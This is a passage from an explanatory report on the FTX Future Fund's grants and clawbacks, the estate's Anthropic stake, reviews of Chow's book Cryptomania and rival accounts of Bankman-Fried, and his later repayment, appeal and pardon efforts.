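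Some of the largest grants went to organisations with ties to the fund's team. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, received just under $14 million, and Giving What We Can received $700,000. MacAskill co-founded both, according to Clearer Thinking. Together they received about $14.6 million, or 11 per cent of what the fund had committed by June.

The fund published these grants openly, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was an obvious choice for anyone who wanted the movement to grow. But the staff described checking regrants for conflicts of interest and described no such check on their own grants, which included the Centre's. An outside reader couldn't tell whether MacAskill had recused himself from the decision. The staff's belief that others would have funded their best projects anyway is also a weak defence, because it implies that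 the money made less difference than its size suggests.

### Resignation, unpaid grants and clawbacks

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill resigned together. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that had funded them. They also warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

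Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) reported the following week that existing recipients didn't know whether they would get their money, and that the loss of promised philanthropy could reach billions. The fund's willingness to back individuals must have made this worse for AI safety in particular, since someone who has left a job to live on a grant lacks the few months of support that a university can usually give a researcher whose grant falls through.

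Grantees who had already received money faced a different worry, that it could be clawed back. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate can often recover payments from the previous two years if the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A charitable grant fits this description well because the donor gets nothing back, and all of the Future Fund's grants fell within the two years.

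In December 2022 FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily. They added that giving an equal sum to another charity, which many grantees might have thought the decent solution, would not protect anyone from a claim. That left grantees to choose between spending the money on work they had already begun and holding it in case the estate asked for it.

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, made the largest known repayment by an effective altruist group. In December 2023 the charities announced a settlement under which they paid the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In October 2023 the estate had also asked the bankruptcy court to help it get information from the Center for AI Safety, a research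 and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, about $6.5 million the nonprofit had received between May and September 2022.

The estate had little reason to try to recover the smallest grants. The 119 below $50,000 came to about $2 million, and lawyers could easily have cost more. The 41 grants and investments of at least $500,000 added up to $109 million, or 83 per cent of the June total.

### The Anthropic shares

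Bankman-Fried's largest investment in AI came from his companies rather than the Future Fund. In the spring of 2022 they invested about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI developer that was founded by former OpenAI employees and presents safety as its purpose. That is 25 times what the fund had committed to AI by June and more than three times the fund's eventual total for all causes.

The $500 million investment in Anthropic also differed from a grant because it bought shares that Bankman-Fried's companies could sell, whereas a grantee owes the donor nothing once the work is done. It didn't pay only for safety research, since Anthropic needed the money to build large models as well as to study them. People who worry about AI disagree on whether helping a careful company compete makes the technology safer or just speeds up the race. Adding the investment to the grants and calling the total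 AI safety funding would assume, without argument, that it makes the technology safer.

After the bankruptcy, the shares belonged to the estate. By 2024, later investment had diluted the stake to a little under 8 per cent of Anthropic. The estate sold about two thirds of the shares that March for $884 million and the rest by June for about $452 million. It received roughly $1.34 billion in total, 2.7 times the purchase price. The estate missed most of Anthropic's later growth, but its job was to raise cash for people who had already waited more than a year for their money.

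## How the book was received, and rival accounts

*Cryptomania* seems to have attracted little attention from major newspapers. Most of its reviews came from the book trade and the crypto press, and even the least enthusiastic reviewer found it easy to read. Reviewers disagreed mainly over Chow's decision to tell so much of FTX's story through people who made and sold NFTs.

### The reviews

Publishers Weekly reviewed the book in June 2024, two months before publication, and called it a "scrupulous postmortem". The magazine credited Chow with listing Bankman-Fried's misdeeds more fully than earlier books had, but preferred his portraits of sincere believers in blockchains, such as Buterin and Owo Anietie. Anietie had hoped to lift his family out of poverty by selling NFTs but grew cynical after FTX failed.

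A columnist at Blockworks, a crypto news company, counted "Cryptomania" as the fifth book about Bankman-Fried and still recommended it. The columnist thought that none of the others had really looked at how FTX hurt the people it claimed to help, and that the chapters on African artists conveyed the human damage better than any earlier book.

The Protos reviewer had mixed feelings about the book. The reviewer thought the best parts were Chow's explanations of how crypto works, but that anyone who had followed the trial would find most of the book familiar. Three or four stories of people who got rich on NFTs and then lost everything were too many for the reviewer, who would rather have read about offshore banks and money laundering. The reviewer, a strong critic of effective altruism, liked the story of Christine Chew, who now works at a charity instead of trying to earn money to give to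 one. Because the reviewer's views were a good reason to welcome Chow's book, the complaints are more informative than the praise.

Simon & Schuster's page for the book (2024) also prints six admiring quotations from other authors. The publisher chose them to help sell the book, so they are weak evidence of its quality.

Ordinary readers mostly liked the book. Its 180 Goodreads ratings average just under four stars out of five, and only three are below three stars. The most common serious complaint is that Chow takes sides. One reader found it odd that he attacks the personality cult around Bankman-Fried while portraying Buterin very flatteringly, including in a scene where Buterin, in a fur suit, walks away from a cheering crowd. Another reader, who had lost a few hundred dollars on FTX, gave up on the book because it spent so long on people with no connection to the company.

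### Whether NFTs explain the collapse

Protos called the link between the NFT crash and the end of FTX "spurious at best". Bankman-Fried didn't understand NFTs or care about art, and FTX wanted a share of that market only because crypto traders were briefly moving their money there.

This seems right about the causes. NFTs were in trouble well before FTX was. In the spring of 2022, Digiday's *One year after embracing the blockchain, Time has earned more than $10M* reported that an NFT of the first-ever tweet, which had sold for $2.9 million, had a top bid of $277. One NFT can't show how the whole market was doing, but the London Review of Books also dates the general downturn in crypto to that spring. So Publishers Weekly probably goes too far in writing that FTX's bankruptcy made the NFT market virtually worthless. The same fall in prices more likely hurt both NFTs and FTX, by driving away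 the artists' buyers and leaving Alameda unable to repay its lenders.

Protos complains that nobody has yet written in detail about how the lender Celsius, the hedge fund 3AC and the Luna token, which all failed before FTX, contributed to its collapse. This gap is awkward for Chow because he blames the crash on a chain of hidden borrowing that included all three.

The NFT chapters are much better at explaining who got hurt. Chow can explain which customers could least afford the loss and why a young artist in Lagos or Harare had money on an exchange in the Bahamas, which the prosecutors' total of $8 billion in stolen deposits doesn't show. His evidence is still a small number of interviews, and one Goodreads reader who welcomed the African and Asian material warned that it might reflect only the views of the few people he spoke to.

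### TIME's own NFT business

Chow criticises other news organisations for their soft coverage of FTX, but according to Protos he never mentions that his employer, TIME, sold NFTs at the height of the boom. Protos says TIME minted (created) over a thousand, a figure that greatly understates the size of the business.

TIME's NFT venture began in early 2021, when the magazine's owner, the Salesforce billionaire Marc Benioff, raised the idea with Edward Felsenthal, its chief executive and editor-in-chief, and Keith Grossman, its president. According to The Fine Print's *How Time Got Hooked on NFTs*, Grossman minted the first ones himself because he wanted to learn how. That September TIME launched TIMEPieces, a series of collections by outside artists, with 4,676 NFTs at about $400 each. They sold out in 45 seconds.

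By the following spring TIME had sold more than 20,000 NFTs, and Grossman told Digiday that the profit exceeded $10 million. TIME had given a similar figure as revenue a few weeks earlier, so the profit may have been smaller. TIME also collected a royalty whenever an owner resold an NFT, so it had a continuing financial interest in a busy market. Two crypto investment firms paid it more than $1 million in cryptocurrency for advertising. Tutova (2023), in *Keith Grossman brought NFTs to 99-year-old Time magazine*, reports that Grossman left early in 2023 for the crypto company MoonPay. Protos describes the project as abandoned.

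Chow's own work was part of this business at least once. In March 2022 TIME announced that it would release a complete issue of the magazine as an NFT, with Chow's cover story on Buterin as the main feature. Selected NFT holders would get the issue free. The presenting partner was Circle, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Chow was also due to join Grossman in discussing the story at an online meeting for TIMEPieces holders.

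None of this shows that Chow made money from NFTs or that anyone told him what to write, and the cover story's title, "The Prince of Crypto Has Concerns", doesn't sound like an advertisement. But Buterin then became the hero of his book, and Chow should have told its readers that the magazine earned royalties from NFT trading and had used his profile of Buterin to please its NFT customers.

### Whether Buterin replaces one cult with another

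The readers who object to Chow's portrayal of Buterin have a point. The case for a decentralised system is that its users don't have to trust anyone in particular. If Ethereum is safer than FTX because nobody controls everyone's coins, it should be safer whether or not its creator is a good man. Buterin's modesty, such as his willingness to take a smaller share of the business, doesn't support that argument. Relying on it may even weaken the argument, since a system that depends on having an admirable founder has the same weakness as FTX.

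Still, admiring Buterin is less dangerous than admiring Bankman-Fried was. People who trusted Bankman-Fried handed him their savings, but nobody has to deposit money with Buterin to use Ethereum.

The bigger problem with the contrast is that it blames one man for too much. Bankman-Fried did not run Celsius, 3AC or Luna, which all failed too, so putting a nicer man in his place would not have prevented the crash of 2022, though it might have prevented the theft.

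### Three explanations of Bankman-Fried's altruism

Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* came out in October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial was starting. Lewis had spent hundreds of hours with him, and he presents the altruism as sincere and based above all on calculation. The London Review of Books illustrates the reasoning with a donor who has $25,000. If saving a life costs $5,000, the money can save five people. The same money spent on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all seven billion people on Earth would save seven on average, so by this reasoning the donor should fund the project.

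On Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried also founded FTX partly because he wanted to give money away. Alameda made $30 million in 2018, but investors took half, and after pay, severance and tax only $1.5 million remained for charity. Bankman-Fried thought this wasn't enough, so he set up an exchange.

Roberts (2023), in *‘Going Infinite’ review*, argued in Fortune that Lewis had been duped. He wrote that Lewis often sounded like an apologist who treated a con man's behaviour as if it came from a higher calling, and that he went easy on effective altruism and on Bankman-Fried's parents. The London Review of Books' reviewer, who knows Lewis, disagreed, and thought he had set out to explain who Bankman-Fried was and had properly left the question of guilt to the court. The reviewer also thought the portrait made the alleged crimes easier to understand, because the man Lewis describes would accept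 an even chance of prison for an even chance of $100 billion to give away.

That is a good defence of treating the altruism as real, since a sincere motive doesn't excuse a theft. But it doesn't answer Roberts's other complaint, that Lewis implies FTX's bankruptcy managers and former lawyers were at least as much to blame for the collapse as Bankman-Fried. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), however, found Lewis's glimpses of the giving unflattering.

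Chow is harsher. According to one Goodreads reader's summary, he calls Bankman-Fried a sociopath in the introduction and treats the whole enterprise as a grift from the start, with charity as part of the sales pitch. This view doesn't easily explain Bankman-Fried's time at Jane Street, when he gave away at least half of what he earned, mostly to animal welfare. He was then an unknown trader in his early twenties with no exchange to promote. Chow's explanation fits his behavior in 2021, when he was rich and famous, much better.

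David Morris, a financial journalist, was on the team at the news site CoinDesk that broke the FTX story. His book *Stealing the Future* came out on 11 November 2025, exactly three years after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, a review for Lawfare, Beck (2026) says Morris argues that effective altruism caused the fraud by teaching Bankman-Fried that the ends justify the means.

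The sellers of Morris's book describe its thesis in weaker terms. The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *Stealing The Future* (2025) refers to ideas that "enabled the crime", while the publisher, Repeater Books, refers to ideologies that "helped cloak" it. These are different claims, because a philosophy can cloak a fraud even if the fraudster doesn't believe in it. Chow would presumably agree that this happened at FTX. To show that effective altruism caused the fraud, Morris has to show that Bankman-Fried believed in it and that he would probably not have stolen the money otherwise.

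Beck thinks Morris doesn't manage it. He compares the way Morris moves between FTX, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and a violent cult to a shotgun blast. Morris also describes a gambling streak in Bankman-Fried that might explain just as much. Beck brings up Elizabeth Holmes, who is in prison over her blood-testing company Theranos. She too believed that faking success for a while would lead to a breakthrough that helped the world, but she was not an effective altruist.

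Beck thinks Morris's best evidence is Bankman-Fried's 20-minute speech at sentencing, in which, instead of asking for mercy, he insisted that FTX would have survived if its figures hadn't leaked. But that is mainly a claim about whether FTX had the money, and plenty of convicted executives with no philosophy have said something similar. Caroline Ellison's testimony is stronger evidence for Morris's view. She told the court that Bankman-Fried rejected rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought the only moral rule was to do whatever maximised utility. She was cooperating with the prosecution, but her account is very close to what he said in public about risk.

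Even so, Bankman-Fried probably didn't learn it from effective altruism. His parents were utilitarians, as Prospect points out, and he was writing on utilitarian message boards before he met MacAskill. MacAskill gave him what he called "a practical course of action", which was a career plan that didn't condone theft.

The 2018 quarrel at Alameda is also hard to fit into Morris's theory. The managers who tried to remove Bankman-Fried, and quit when they failed, were effective altruists. So were Gary Wang and Caroline Ellison, who stayed and later helped him commit the fraud. The movement therefore can't explain why one group left and the other stayed. It may have made those who stayed more willing to trust him, which would be a serious charge but a smaller one than Morris's.

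Beck is closer to Chow and suspects that the altruism may have been a convenient facade. He cites the recent conversion to Donald Trump's politics as a sign of how readily Bankman-Fried changes his beliefs. This is weak evidence about the earlier period, because Bankman-Fried faces decades in prison and so has a reason to flatter the president, whereas he had no such reason to flatter a philosopher when he was a student at MIT.

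### Repayment, appeal and pardon

Most of FTX's customers have done better than expected in November 2022. With a fifth round of payments due to start on 31 July 2026, the estate listed total payouts of 105 per cent on customers' approved claims and 120 per cent on "convenience" claims, a class usually meant for small creditors. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) adds that some claims are still in dispute, so not everybody has been paid.

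The percentages look generous partly because the court valued each coin at its price on 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the crash. A customer whose coins were worth $1,000 that day gets $1,050. If the coins have since tripled in price, that is 35 per cent of their current value, and the customer has also waited years for it.

This qualifies Chow's account of the harm to people but doesn't refute it. Liam Vries, the Zimbabwean artist whom Chow interviewed for TIME, lost access to about $2,260. An approved claim for that amount would pay him roughly $2,370 to $2,710. But he went without the money when he was selling little art, and the estate owes nothing to artists whose NFTs simply lost their value.

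Repayment hasn't helped Bankman-Fried in court so far, either. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Pardon Desperation Deepens as Second Circuit Denies Appeal* that the appeals panel unanimously upheld his conviction in June 2026 and called the evidence against him "robust". The panel also treated the $11.02 billion forfeiture as a punishment, separate from any money that customers get back.

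On 10 September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he argues that evidence of victims' losses doesn't belong in a prosecution of this type, and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutional "crushing fine". The government's response was due on 16 November. As of late October, the court had not set a date for deciding whether to hear the case.

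His other hope is President Trump. In January and February 2026 he dictated posts for X over a prison phone, praising the administration and attacking Joe Biden's. One thread was titled "Why I became a Republican in 2022". A conversion in 2022 would bear on Chow's claim that Bankman-Fried gave to Republicans secretly to buy influence over crypto regulation. If the conversion was real, some of those gifts might have been sincere, but he has an obvious motive for claiming it now.

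Bankman-Fried formally applied for a pardon in June, according to Justice Department records reported in Law360's *Bankman-Fried Seeks Trump Pardon On FTX Fraud Conviction*. Hoffman (2026), in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn 'Captain Ahab' Judge*, noticed that he had chosen a category of clemency that takes effect only after a sentence is complete, though a president can ignore such categories. Without a pardon, he is due for release in 2044. When The Economist interviewed him in prison on 20 October, he still maintained that he was innocent and that FTX had suffered "a run on the bank".
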